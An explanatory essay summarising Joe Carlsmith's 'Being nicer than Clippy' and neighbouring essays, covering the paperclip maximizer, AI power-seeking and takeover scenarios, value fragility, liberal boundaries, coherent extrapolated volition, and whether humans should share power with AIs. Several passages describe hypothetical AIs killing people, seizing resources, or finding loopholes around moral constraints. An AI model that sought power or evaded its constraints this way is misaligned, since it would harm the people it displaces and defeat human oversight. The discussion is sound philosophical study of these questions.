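# Joe Carlsmith's "Being nicer than Clippy": how to treat AIs whose values differ from ours

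## The paperclip maximizer and the worry about control, up to January 2024

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published the essay *Being nicer than Clippy* online on 16 January 2024. Carlsmith argues that human ethics covers how to live with agents who want different things, as well as preferences about how the universe's resources are used, and that people should apply the part about living with others to AIs. Carlsmith sums this up by saying that humans should be "the sort of species that aliens wouldn't fear the way we fear paperclippers".

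The essay is the sixth of ten in the series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with at least the full range of human mental abilities. Much of the series responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose writings did much to frame and popularize the fear that AI might destroy humanity. The first five essays develop a worry that the usual reasons for this fear push people toward wanting far too much control over the future. "Being nicer than Clippy" offers part of a remedy. Carlsmith then discusses C. S. Lewis's attack on shaping the values of later generations, spends two essays on an attitude of respect and receptiveness he calls "green", and ends by defending some of the mistrust and control he had questioned. In his summary of the series, Carlsmith asks readers to keep the philosophy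 separate from the forecasting, because anyone who concludes that advanced AI has a real chance of killing everyone needs very little philosophy to start working on the problem.

### The paperclip maximizer

A paperclip maximizer is an imagined superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. According to *The Technology of Liberalism*, its nickname, Clippy, comes from a much-parodied feature of Microsoft Office. Clippy kills everyone, without ill will, because human bodies contain atoms that could become paperclips and because living humans might interfere. It then converts whatever else it can reach into paperclips.

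The story works only if intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis. In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, Carlsmith (2024) explains it through David Hume's claim that reason is a slave of the passions. Intelligence helps an agent learn facts, spot contradictions and steer the world, but the direction has to come from what the agent already cares about. A smarter Clippy would therefore make more paperclips and have no reason to stop wanting them.

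Carlsmith doubts that moral realism would stop AIs from behaving like Clippy. If moral truths exist regardless of what anyone thinks, a sufficiently intelligent AI could perhaps discover them as it discovers theorems, and change its behavior. But if such truths have no influence on the natural world, humans have no better reason than Clippy to think that their own intuitions track them. If minds can learn these truths through reason, then humans, aliens and AIs should all arrive at the same morality once they are intelligent enough, which is a bold prediction. A realist can reply that AIs will know what is good without caring about it, but then Clippy's behavior wouldn't change. Carlsmith leans toward moral anti-realism, the view that no moral truths hold independently of the attitudes of those who value things, and he reads Yudkowsky as an anti-realist too.

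The story also assumes that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek power. More energy, more computers and fewer opponents help as much with curing cancer or fetching coffee as with making paperclips, at least for an agent that wants its goal achieved as thoroughly as possible. In the third essay, "When 'yang' goes wrong", Carlsmith calls this assumption one of the weaker parts of the case for AI catastrophe, and says the chance that it is false is a key source of hope. An agent gains little from ruling the world if extra resources quickly stop being useful to it, or if it cares only about the near future. And an agent that would accept power that came with no downsides, including moral ones, is very different from one that plots to get it.

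On Carlsmith's account, Yudkowsky chose paperclips to keep his audience from sympathizing with the AI, as they might have if it had wanted to write symphonies. "Paperclips" came to stand for any outcome that is as good as random from a human point of view. Because the goal is so empty, readers easily conclude that the preferences of an agent like Clippy deserve no weight, a view that Carlsmith says Yudkowsky does not endorse. Carlsmith calls the example an unfortunate cartoon and thinks people would do better to ask where today's training methods lead once an AI starts improving itself.

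### Gentleness, mistrust and the wish for control

Carlsmith begins the series with two documentaries about people and animals. In *My Octopus Teacher*, the filmmaker Craig Foster dives every day in a kelp forest off South Africa until a wary octopus reaches out and touches his hand. *Grizzly Man*, by Werner Herzog, is about Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among Alaskan grizzlies and refused to use bear mace or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003, one of the bears killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to look for a fellow creature in the bears, but a creature with its own feelings and interests can still kill people. AIs may be harder to read than bears, since developers train them to seem human and they may have their own incentives to seem more like us than they are.

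Herzog saw in the bears' faces only "the overwhelming indifference of nature", and Carlsmith finds a similar outlook in Yudkowsky. He calls it deep atheism, a basic mistrust of both Nature and bare intelligence as sources of good outcomes. A deep atheist rejects the idea of a benevolent creator, as any atheist does, but also asks why anything else should be benevolent by default. If good outcomes are like sandcastles, very particular arrangements of sand, then a universe without a designer is as unlikely to produce them as shaking a box of sand is to produce a castle. (Carlsmith points out that this depends on one's ethics. If the good is simply the absence of suffering, most arrangements of the sand would be fairly good.) Given orthogonality, intelligence does not make good outcomes the default either. Yudkowsky does trust the human heart, up to a point, because nature happened to equip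 people to care about pleasure, love and friendship. Without a detailed inheritance from human morals, he writes, any future "will contain almost nothing of worth".

An agent surrounded by indifference has every reason to want control, or in Carlsmith's terms, to prefer yang to yin. He borrows the words from Chinese cosmology, using yang for active, controlling agency and yin for receptive, yielding agency. In "Meditations on Moloch", the blogger Scott Alexander wanted a "Gardener over the entire universe" to stop competition from destroying everything people value. Yudkowsky has argued that somebody must use AI to prevent everyone else from building a catastrophic one. To show roughly how much power this would take, he gave the example of burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, but added that he did not actually advocate it.

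Carlsmith wants readers to take seriously the poor record of people who try to plan an economy, design the perfect city or fix their partner. He also considers a stripped-down version of Yudkowsky's picture, in which an agent is a set of values plus some power to pursue them, and nearly every clever agent would want the galaxies. In this picture, humans can't fault Clippy for being grabby, because they are grabby too, and can complain only that the wrong values won. Ordinary political culture is much more suspicious of power-seeking. When people hear that Bob is seeking power, they tend to worry before checking whether his values match theirs, and they have built individual rights and checks and balances partly on that suspicion.

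### Hanson's charge that people "other" the AIs

The economist Robin Hanson turns the same suspicion on those who worry about AI. To "other" a group is to treat its members as alien and threatening because they are not one's own. Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, reconstructs Hanson's charge in three steps:

1. People worried about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are likelier to murder, steal and overthrow governments, and likelier to have values that would leave the future worth almost nothing (two worries that Carlsmith later pulls apart).
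2. In fact neither of these things is true.
3. So the extra fear is an arbitrary partiality toward one's own group.

Almost all the disagreement is about step 2. Hanson defends this step because he thinks AIs will be more like us, and our human descendants less like us, than people worried about AI suppose.

Robin Hanson has long argued that peace with AIs depends more on law than on shared values. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compared living among far more capable robots to retiring abroad. A retiree looks for congenial company, low prices and a law that protects her savings, and hardly cares how the locals answer surveys about their values. When the philosopher David Chalmers warned that powerful AIs with the wrong values would bring disaster, Hanson replied in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace among people who share few values. He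 added in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (2023) that companies will build early AIs to fill human roles, so the AIs should pick up many human habits and styles of thought.

For the other half, Hanson offers an argument from history in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023). Human cultures are very plastic, and over the last hundred thousand years they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He concludes that our descendants will soon hold values strange to us, with or without AI, possibly within our lifetimes. He writes, "Our default future was never going to be aligned." His Quillette essay, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), applies the same thought to machines, arguing that we should free our artificial descendants to choose what they will become.

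The evidence that partiality explains the fear is weaker. After more than a dozen conversations with people on various sides of the debate, Hanson noticed that those who expect AIs to think in alien ways also tend to expect them to be deceptive and good at conspiring. These people also tend to place a lower moral value on AIs' experiences. He takes this as a sign that the opinions have a common cause, which is siding with humans. But anyone persuaded by the orthogonality argument would hold many of the same opinions, and Hanson allows that the causation can run both ways.

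Carlsmith does not think prejudice explains Yudkowsky's worry, because Yudkowsky cares about the welfare of sentient AIs and has nothing against minds made of silicon. Carlsmith also thinks some differences deserve fear. If Bob is fond of murder and his neighbours are not, they have reason to be afraid of him. He then rejects two of Hanson's supporting arguments. He thinks Hanson moves too quickly from AIs that fit into the human economy to AIs with human-like values. Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) fairly paraphrases the reason for doubt, as given in a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Someone who knew only that natural selection shaped humans would have had great trouble predicting ice cream or sex with contraception.

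Carlsmith also doubts that law will restrain AIs once they hold most of the hard power. This seems the more serious gap. The retiree's savings are safe only while somebody able to enforce the law wants to. Hanson mentions in his reply to Chalmers that most horses could not earn their keep after the car arrived. His answer for humans is modest savings and secure property rights, but the dispute is about whether those rights would stay secure.

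Hanson has a stronger point about unity. A reader raised it in the comments on Carlsmith's essay, asking why AIs would unite against humans when clever people do not band together to rob everyone else. Another reader answered that divided AIs might leave humans no better off than united ones unless many of them were reliably on humanity's side.

Carlsmith remains uneasy about setting the values of future people, and he thinks efforts to set the values of AIs should prompt the same unease. He feels this despite an argument for more control. If Hanson is right that human values, left alone, will drift until they produce a world we would find worthless even after full reflection, anyone who cares about the future seems to need more control over it. Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks failed to make us more Greek. Carlsmith considers this a poor test, because nearly every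 creature is glad of the process that gave it its values, and even beings devoted to maximizing suffering would be. He asks instead whether the Greeks themselves would approve on reflection. If argument could have convinced Aristotle that slavery is wrong, then by his own standards he would have been mistaken to stop later people from abolishing it. But Hanson denies that reasoning did much to change human values, so he cannot rely on this reassurance. He is left recommending a future that would horrify us even on reflection, and its appeal is hard to see.

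### An even deeper atheism

Two days later, Carlsmith added to the discomfort in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). He starts from Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, meaning that if you leave out one component of what humans care about and optimize hard for the rest, you lose nearly everything worthwhile. Without boredom, the best future might be a single perfect experience repeated forever. Without a concern for contact with reality, people might spend their lives inside machines that give them pleasant illusions. Without consciousness, there would be flourishing but nobody to enjoy it. The AI researcher Katja Grace has pointed out that these omissions are rather specific, and that a general argument would have to cover many kinds of small errors.

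The nearest thing to such an argument that Carlsmith has seen is extremal Goodhart, a variant of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Call the true goal *U* and a slightly wrong version of it *V*. Across familiar situations the two go together, so that whatever scores well on *V* usually scores well on *U*. A very powerful optimizer, however, searches a far larger space for the point where *V* is highest, and out there the correlation breaks down. Knowing that *V* is at its maximum then tells us nothing about *U*, and the best guess for *U* is its average over the whole space:

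E[*U* | *V* at its maximum] ≈ E[*U*]

The average arrangement of matter and energy is a dull jumble, worth next to nothing, so that is what we should expect to get.

Carlsmith does not think this argument is conclusive, and says that its defenders need to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. The equation holds only if the correlation breaks down completely, because if some of it survives at the extreme, the maximum of *V* may still contain a good deal of *U*.

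The same reasoning applies to humans. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. They have similar habits of thought, even share blogging communities, and agree on everyday questions such as whether to cure a painful disease. But if each could optimize the universe, the classical utilitarian would fill it with bliss and the negative utilitarian would empty it, since nobody suffers in an empty universe. Scott Alexander compares moral systems to two train lines that share a track through the middle of the map and finish at opposite ends of it. Classical utilitarians could even split over slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, until one faction's ideal universe seemed as worthless to another as a universe full of paperclips.

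Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that humans, who share bodies, genes and ways of growing up, would come to agree if they reflected long enough. It may be true, but the arguments for fearing AI make it harder to believe. Yudkowsky argues that reality "hits back" at false beliefs but not at odd goals, so an agent sorting out its conflicting motives could end up with almost any goals. Soares expects the first AI minds to be messy, with final aims that depend on the details of how they sort themselves out, which describes people fairly well too. Many human wants are also partial: Bob wants things for Bob, and Sally wants them for Sally. Such wants may be soon satisfied and leave plenty of room for generous ones, but then perhaps engineers could build AIs whose wants are soon satisfied as well.

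Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that only one's present self could safely control the future. Nobody else has exactly the same values, and a book, a love affair or something as trivial as indigestion might change one's own.

Carlsmith says plainly that this is not Yudkowsky's view. He is describing where a set of ideas tends to lead: that clever agents seek power, that something will optimize the future intensely, that value is fragile, and that ethical reflection has no fixed endpoint. Anyone who accepts all four needs a further reason not to follow them all the way. Carlsmith thinks such reasons are not hard to find, and he expects that many humans would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. But if small differences between humans are not fatal, that is also some evidence about how much small differences between humans and AIs matter.

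Much of the horror of the paperclip maximizer comes from putting one agent in sole charge of everything. Humans had different goals before AI too, and they have managed partly because none of them has had total power over the rest. Carlsmith suggests that, seen this way, AI alignment, the effort to give AIs the right values, starts to look like a problem about the balance of power. He does not find this very reassuring, because AI could upset the existing balance, and rival AIs, some wanting staples and others thumbtacks, might reach a settlement that excludes humans with nothing to trade.

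A reader objected that if adding powerful agents with different values were bad for us in itself, ordinary population growth would be bad too, but an Earth of 800 million people does not seem better than one of 8 billion. The objection is evidence against any general fear of newcomers, but not against Carlsmith's narrower claim that people can expect poor treatment when agents indifferent to them hold roughly all the power. He concludes that goodness needs enough power behind it to be protected, which is much less than a dictator has. This does not settle how agents who cannot trust each other's values should share a world.

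## The essay's case for niceness and boundaries, January 2024

Carlsmith opens "Being nicer than Clippy" by comparing Clippy, the paperclip maximizer, with a classical utilitarian. Each wants as much of the universe as possible to take its favorite form. The utilitarian's favorite is hedonium, an imagined material that yields as much pleasure as physics allows. Human bodies produce pleasure very inefficiently, so a utilitarian with enough power and no other values would take people apart to make hedonium, just as Clippy would to make paperclips.

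Critics more often make this complaint about negative utilitarians, who reply that classical utilitarianism is just as deadly. Carlsmith agrees, and he thinks the problem is the same whatever a maximizer wants to fill the galaxies with. Yudkowsky, who is not a utilitarian, hopes to fill them with what he calls "Fun", but anyone who cared only about maximizing Fun would also find better uses for the atoms in a human body.

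The argument concerns utilitarianism in theory and under extreme power, because utilitarians in ordinary life have good practical reasons not to kill. Murder provokes retaliation, and anyone who calculates that a murder would be for the best has probably miscalculated. But those reasons weaken as an agent becomes harder to hurt and better at calculating, and a superintelligence would be both. To treat living beings differently than Clippy would, humans therefore need more than a preference for turning matter into something better than paperclips.

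### Niceness

Carlsmith finds an example of niceness in Yudkowsky's interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Yudkowsky asked Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by extremely slow-moving aliens, whose society has some equivalent of factory farming and is very different from the one Fridman would want. Yudkowsky granted that Fridman is presumably "nice" and would not slaughter the aliens on his way out, and Fridman eventually agreed. A preference for matter being arranged in the right way can't explain why Fridman would spare them, because creatures are hardly ever the best use of their own atoms by somebody else's standards.

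Carlsmith explains that nice people give others' preferences some intrinsic weight. The aliens' wish not to die is therefore a reason not to kill them, though other reasons could outweigh it. Caring about someone's preferences is different from caring about her welfare. For example, a woman may want her sister to be spared pain that the woman herself would never hear about. Granting this wish wouldn't improve the woman's own welfare, but a nice person would still give it weight.

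Carlsmith thinks niceness toward agents with different values means not killing, enslaving or oppressing them, treating them with dignity, and helping them on their own terms when doing so takes little sacrifice. It doesn't mean adopting their goals or converting them to ours, and he objects to a suggestion he finds in Soares that humans should teach aliens the value of friendship. Carlsmith allows that Yudkowsky may be right that niceness is an accident of human evolution, or at least of evolution in general, and that AIs won't have it by default. But the essay is about how humans should treat other agents, whether or not those agents are nice in return.

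Carlsmith rejects preference utilitarianism, which would extend niceness to satisfying everyone's preferences, added together. He sees its appeal for a moral anti-realist who feels uneasy about imposing an arbitrary will on the world, but he objects to it because of what some agents want. If enough sadists in distant galaxies wanted somebody to suffer in a particular desert that they would never see, the view would require torture. With enough paperclip maximizers, it would require making paperclips over saving lives. And if merely possible people count too, every conceivable wish has someone behind it, and it becomes unclear what the view requires. A nice agent therefore has to keep some values of its own.

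### Two worries and a harmless hobby

People who fear Clippy usually say that it has the wrong values. Carlsmith separates this into two worries. One is that AIs will kill everyone, steal, or violently overthrow governments. The other is that AIs will come to steer the future by their own values and leave it worth almost nothing.

Under ordinary morality, you may kill five people who break into your house to kill you if you have no other way to survive. If you are dying on the way to the hospital, you may not run over five people in the road. In both cases five people die so that you can live, but only the intruders are attacking you. An AI that attacks people puts itself in the intruders' position. Carlsmith adds that humans would have built this intruder themselves, without enough care and for motives that were not always admirable.

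Carlsmith then considers a case without violence. He imagines a liberal society much like ours, except that it includes a sect that arose in the 1960s and has been growing since. Its members are kind, cooperative and careful to obey the law, and they mainly want to use their own money to make paperclips. They stack boxes of them in garages and backyards, and the richer members own warehouses. Carlsmith stresses that he is not predicting that AIs will behave like this.

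By liberal standards, it is hard to say what is wrong with neighbors who listen to noise music, collect stamps, practice Mormonism or watch bad television drunk, and nobody proposes to stop them. Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preference" for a preference about what other people do within a space that is properly theirs. Liberals divide the world into such spaces, including a person's body, property and private choices, and ask others to stay out unless they have consent. Someone who ranks whole worlds from better to worse has trouble doing this, because those spaces are part of the world too. For example, a utilitarian can measure how little pleasure a neighbor named Jim gets from his television and conclude that he ought to be listening to Mozart. Jim's walls protect him only if others lack the power to break through them or have scruples about doing so, and Yudkowsky fears a future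 in which AIs have all the power and no scruples.

A private space does not protect everything that happens inside it. Parents may not torture their children in their own home, and Carlsmith thinks some atrocities justify crossing a national border. The usual justification for intervening is that someone inside the boundary is violating someone else's boundaries. He expects such cases to become harder once people can use a home computer to create minds that suffer.

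Yudkowsky's science fiction depends on the same distinction. He wrote the novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) partly to illustrate points about metaethics, the study of what moral claims are. In its first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human ship meets a crystalline species whose adults eat all but about one in a hundred of their young. The children have full-sized brains, can talk, and protest while the adults eat them. The custom began as a way to avoid famine. The aliens kept it even after they acquired the technology to have only one child each, because their whole morality had grown up around it. In a later chapter, *The Super Happy People*, the human leader Akon says that his crew want to respect the aliens' choices and nature, but that the children are "unwilling victims".

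Carlsmith notes that when Yudkowsky wants people to consider taking over an alien world, he gives them victims. With Fridman, he cited war and factory farming, but he also said the point is simply that Fridman and the aliens want different kinds of world. Carlsmith replies that for a liberal, this difference isn't enough to justify a takeover. If Fridman woke up among peaceful paperclip makers whose civilization had no suffering and very little happiness, he should mostly leave them alone, and perhaps move to another planet.

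The exception for victims could justify a lot of meddling. The species that gives *The Super Happy People* its title has abolished pain, and it sees human bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic trouble as suffering that someone ought to end. Its members promise to come whenever any child calls for pain to stop. Their case against humanity looks uncomfortably like humanity's case against the baby-eaters. One reader of the story opposed war on the baby-eaters for this reason, asking how we would want a stronger species to treat us. Carlsmith could reply that eating a child violates the child's boundaries and letting it scrape its knee does not. That seems right, but it relies on a view about which harms count, and he doesn't claim to have settled on one.

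### Why niceness needs boundaries

If a nice agent only gives some weight to what others want, why wouldn't it still take their things when it wanted them badly enough? A simple inequality, which is not Carlsmith's, shows the difficulty. Suppose that an agent would gain *G* by taking something, that the owner would lose *L*, and that both can be put on one scale. If the agent multiplies the owner's loss by a fixed weight *w*, it takes the thing whenever

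*G* > *wL*

With a weight of 1,000 and a loss of 1, any gain *G* above 1,000 outweighs the loss. A modest weight may still save lives when *G* is small. For example, the atoms in a human body are worth very little to an agent that has galaxies to use, so even slight niceness could protect the person. But if the person owns a galaxy, or stands in the way of one, *G* can exceed any weight fixed in advance.

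An agent that respects a boundary rules out taking the thing without consent before it compares gains and losses, so the size of *G* doesn't matter. But many philosophers accept moral constraints only up to a threshold. They would refuse to push a man in front of a trolley to save five people, but would do it to save enough people. In a footnote, Carlsmith concedes that these constraints run into the same trouble, because the amount of hedonium at stake can quickly pass any such threshold.

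An absolute constraint would hold whatever the stakes, but it would also forbid small violations that prevent enormous ones, which Carlsmith does not want. His exceptions depend mainly on the kind of gain. Stopping a genocide can justify crossing a border, but making any amount of hedonium cannot. This rule is better than a threshold based only on the size of the gain, though it leaves open how much force a given rescue would justify.

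### When the paperclip lovers get rich

Carlsmith next supposes that the paperclip lovers, so far a minority with a hobby, are smarter, more productive and better coordinated than everyone else. They make the whole society richer and healthier, all their trades are informed and voluntary, and their political influence is entirely legitimate. Within a few decades they will have more power than all other groups combined. He also stipulates that they will keep respecting everyone's rights. Everyone else will keep a secure backyard, very large by today's standards, but most of the future's resources will become paperclips.

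Carlsmith gives no figures, so the following ones are only an illustration. Say the paperclip lovers start with 1% of all wealth and their wealth grows by 8% a year, while everyone else's grows by 2%. After *t* years, the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's is

(1/99) × (1.08/1.02)^*t*

They pass half of all wealth after about 80 years. By then the others, as a group, are about five times richer than at the start. After 200 years the others hold only about 0.1% of the total but are more than fifty times richer than at the start.

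The others now have far more than before of whatever an economy can keep producing. But they are much less able to buy things in fixed supply, such as land or distant galaxies, because they are bidding against a group with more than 900 times their wealth.

Carlsmith thinks that turning nearly all reachable resources into paperclips would be a "catastrophic waste of potential", even if everyone's basic rights were secure. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that about twenty billion galaxies are reachable. But Carlsmith doesn't think the waste would be an invasion, because nobody owns those galaxies yet. He compares the dispute to two countries racing to settle uninhabited land. He admits that this comparison has colonial overtones, which is why it matters so much that the land is uninhabited. He still takes land use seriously, since most wars are fought over land and many human and animal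 lineages have died out for lack of it.

According to Carlsmith, talk of "different values" blurs the distinction between defending one's boundaries against an aggressor, competing within the rules with someone who wants other things, and becoming the aggressor to get what one wants. Someone competing with people who love paperclips may try hard to win, but she can't claim the same right to use force as someone fighting off an invasion. The more differences in values people treat as grounds for force, the more they are asking for either violence or uniform values.

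A reader writing as Q Home doubted that the trades could really be voluntary when their result was so predictable and other groups rejected it, and thought they looked like coercion. Carlsmith stipulates that each trade is voluntary, and each does leave both sides better off, but nobody consented to their combined result. A liberal state might respond with taxes or limits on concentrated wealth, and Carlsmith says in a footnote that one can wonder why the political order in his story lets things go so far. He sets that question aside, which simplifies the thought experiment but leaves out the step a real society would probably argue about most.

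Carlsmith thinks liberal rules alone do not guarantee a good future. A world could respect property and pass its laws democratically while love, joy, beauty and even consciousness disappeared. His example is a libertarian world in which every sentient being eventually dies, loses its property or is outcompeted, all by legal means. To keep joy in the world, agents who care about joy need enough power to protect it. He therefore wants some active effort, which he calls "yang", on behalf of the things he loves, alongside respect for those who do not love them.

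### Four objections from readers

The essay drew a long discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. A reader called Slimepriestess complained that Carlsmith doesn't distinguish literal paperclips from alien values that we just don't understand. Slimepriestess argued that nobody finds paperclips beautiful, any more than tyres or bank statements, but that someone who dislikes death metal can still admire its artistry. Slimepriestess similarly expected to find something to appreciate in whatever an alien mind considered wonderful, because novelty seems intrinsic to agency.

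Paperclips suit the argument about tolerance because they are dull. If people should leave a neighbor alone when his hobby is worthless to them, they should certainly do so when it is strange and interesting. The claim that a future full of paperclips would be a catastrophic waste is easier to challenge, because it depends on the paperclips really being worthless. Carlsmith doesn't estimate how much value a human would find in a future built by minds with very different goals. Slimepriestess offers a hunch, but the arguments that value is fragile support the opposite conclusion.

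The commenter oligo had nearly the opposite concern. Human paperclip lovers would have favorite brands, rival sects and heroes of the movement, and they would still care about friends and sex. Their grandchildren might well lose interest. None of this would be true of Clippy, so readers may feel relaxed about the sect for reasons that do not apply to an AI. Carlsmith advises anyone who imagines the story with humans to make their values different enough. He can also say that the duty to respect a peaceful neighbor does not depend on finding him familiar. But oligo has found a weakness in the thought experiment, because Carlsmith stipulates that the paperclips go on forever, and readers who silently expect the fashion to pass will underrate the loss.

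RogerDearnaley defended utilitarianism by arguing that a sensible utilitarian counts what each citizen enjoys, including the paperclips, and also counts the freedom to do as one likes at home, since people plainly value it. Maximizing the sum would then favor liberal tolerance. Carlsmith accepts that someone could rank worlds by how well they respect boundaries, though he says few people do. As in the inequality above, a large enough gain elsewhere outweighs freedom if freedom is just one item in the sum, and RogerDearnaley's own proviso is that the paperclips must not massively reduce anyone else's utility. Treating freedom as a limit on what anyone may do to increase the sum would avoid this problem, but the view would no longer be utilitarian in the usual sense. A utilitarian of RogerDearnaley's kind would still behave far better than Clippy in most situations, and whether freedom was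 an item in the sum or a limit would matter mainly when the stakes were enormous.

The most damaging comment came from tailcalled, who had come to think that liberalism is wrong. Tailcalled argued that an agent barred from particular actions will look for the nearest action that isn't barred. Carlsmith mentions this problem himself, citing Yudkowsky's prediction that AIs given moral constraints would do this. Boundaries can also protect too much, as when residents stop new housing because it would block their sunlight. They are also hard to draw, because a parent who abuses a child and a parent who has the child vaccinated both override the child's wishes about its own body. The difference is harm, which societies define through messy political fights. An AI devoted to enforcing boundaries would give people a reason to frame whatever they want as a matter of boundary violations.

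Carlsmith concedes much of this. He asks when something becomes someone's property, whether wild animals have rights to their territory, and whether a state may tax rich paperclip lovers to help poor staple lovers. He claims only that people already have some ethic for living with those who differ from them. Niceness also helps with the loopholes, because an agent that cares what its neighbor wants has less reason to look for permitted ways to hurt him. When another reader, xpym, defended liberalism as the best known alternative to war, tailcalled suggested negotiating so that each side gets as much of what it wants as possible. With the baby-eaters, humans would have to agree to care only about human children, but tailcalled acknowledged that the story rules this out.

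The essay contains no answer to one of tailcalled's objections. If every being of a certain kind has boundaries that others must respect, somebody could manufacture enormous numbers of the simplest being that qualifies, and everyone else would have to respect each copy's boundaries. Human societies have never faced this problem because nobody can create huge numbers of new people quickly.

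## Whether to share power with AIs: the proposal and the objections

Carlsmith thinks humans may owe some AIs a say in how society is run, which goes beyond leaving peaceful AIs alone. He argues for this using Yudkowsky's proposal for what people should do with a superintelligent AI if they could make it do exactly what they meant.

### Extrapolating what everyone wants

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a man named Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. His "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. An AI could treat harder questions the same way, by working out what Fred would want if he knew more, thought faster, were more the person he wished to be, and had grown up further alongside other people. Under coherent extrapolated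 volition (CEV), the AI does this for all of humankind and acts where the results agree.

The AI would consider how strong and settled people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them. A strong, settled wish held by 10% of humanity could cancel a weak and confused preference held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later online reference page, nearly everyone might object to being turned into paperclips, while people might never agree about pizza toppings. The AI should then stop the paperclip maximizers but not interfere with pizza toppings. The page also warns that CEV is much too difficult for anyone's first advanced AI.

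The AI's "extrapolation base" is the group of people whose wishes it extrapolates. Yudkowsky imagines programmers who could include only themselves, and he tells them to include all of humanity. On Arbital's account, someone who extrapolates only herself and her friends is being a jerk to everybody else. She would also struggle to win support, because she could hardly persuade others that the AI should follow her wishes and not someone else's. Including everyone is the obvious compromise, and people can agree to it before anybody knows what the AI will conclude. It would also reduce the programmers' temptation to seize the future. Carlsmith finds other reasons in Yudkowsky's writing, including fairness and acting as you would want others to act in your place.

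Carlsmith raises a puzzle about whose values an AI should extrapolate. If there are no moral truths beyond what people would value on reflection, then the right choice for the programmers is whatever they would want on reflection, so it seems they can't go wrong by having the AI extrapolate only their own values. If those values turn out to include fairness, the AI will discover this and share the future with everyone anyway.

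Carlsmith answers that you can learn what you should have done when it is too late to do it. Suppose your mother is drowning and, instead of saving her, you ask a genie what to do. The genie may tell you, correctly, that you should have saved her. Someone who takes over the world to learn whether she ought to do so could make the same kind of mistake. People also find it easier to cooperate with someone who won't grab power when she thinks she can get away with it.

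### The parity argument

Suppose that by the time the programmers choose the extrapolation base, humans already share the world with many AIs that are at least as intelligent as humans but have very different values. Suppose also that these AIs are moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that the programmers should include them. Excluding them for not being human would be speciesism, a prejudice in favor of one's own species. The programmers might instead exclude them because their values would make the future worse by human standards. But many humans' values would also make the future worse by each programmer's standards, so the same reasoning could lead the programmers to include only themselves.

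The argument is about AIs that already exist and is not a reason to create more. In 2008, Yudkowsky's main advice was not to create such AIs until people were much better prepared. Carlsmith agrees, but worries that humanity will need a better plan. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, the computer engineer Wei Dai is pessimistic about having enough time. He thinks treating AIs well may depend on understanding consciousness, and that some problems of this sort will probably remain unsolved without a long pause in AI development, perhaps several decades.

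Carlsmith sets conditions on inclusion. He does not want to tolerate AIs that intend to murder everyone, sadists who use their backyards as torture chambers, or people who demand slaves who can suffer. Yudkowsky worries that a parasitic wasp might still want to lay its eggs inside everybody if humans raised its intelligence. He also worries that so many humans might want suffering slaves that humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would approve of them. Carlsmith replies that liberalism already objects to these wishes, whoever has them. He does not claim that liberalism is neutral, since deciding what to tolerate means taking a stand and probably relies on values that some minds would reject.

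The method of combining everyone's wishes can also give cruel people far too much power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a model in which rival moral theories negotiate as if in a parliament. In the original version, each delegate starts from a random chance of becoming dictator. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with showing how badly this could go. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Count heaven as 1 and an empty future as 0. If negotiations fail, the other 99% can expect

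0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

They would do slightly better to give up the whole future in exchange for a promise that nobody will build the hell. This could also happen in a parliament of humans, so it is no special reason to exclude AIs. But limits on what members may do to one another have to apply during the bargaining, because threats can do damage before anyone carries them out.

### Whether an AI has to be sentient

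Carlsmith is unusually open to extending tolerance and respect even to an AI that wants things and pursues them cleverly but feels nothing. He doubts that present ideas of consciousness are clear enough for us to decide who deserves moral concern. He fears that people will one day look back on them as we look back on phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things. He also imagines aliens who examine human brains, fail to find the exact mechanism they care about, and conclude that humans don't matter. Rules of tolerance also exist partly to help agents cooperate, so it isn't obvious that only agents with feelings should benefit from them.

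But Carlsmith still needs a way to distinguish a thermostat from an AI that deserves respect. His tentative answer combines agency, mental sophistication and whether the being would have been a good cooperation partner in other circumstances. He admits that he would need to say much more.

Paradiddle, a reader of the essay, thought it unclear whether Carlsmith was arguing for caution because nobody can be sure which AIs are sentient, or arguing that an AI might matter morally without being sentient. The case for caution is fairly familiar, but Paradiddle found it hard to see how something with no experience could be a moral patient. Carlsmith's story about the aliens makes the aliens' test look parochial, but a human could answer that the aliens are mistaken, because humans do have experiences. The parity argument doesn't depend on resolving this, since Carlsmith assumes for the rest of the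 essay that the AIs are sentient.

### Whether humans could share power later

In the discussion under Carlsmith's essay, Dai argued for excluding AIs for a reason that did not depend on their species. Humans or their descendants might one day become very good philosophers and, after millions of years of study, decide which moral theory is right. If they had already handed most of the universe to AIs with different values, they might have too little left to act on the answer. Dai thinks humans should keep power until they know which theory is right, since they can always hand it over later.

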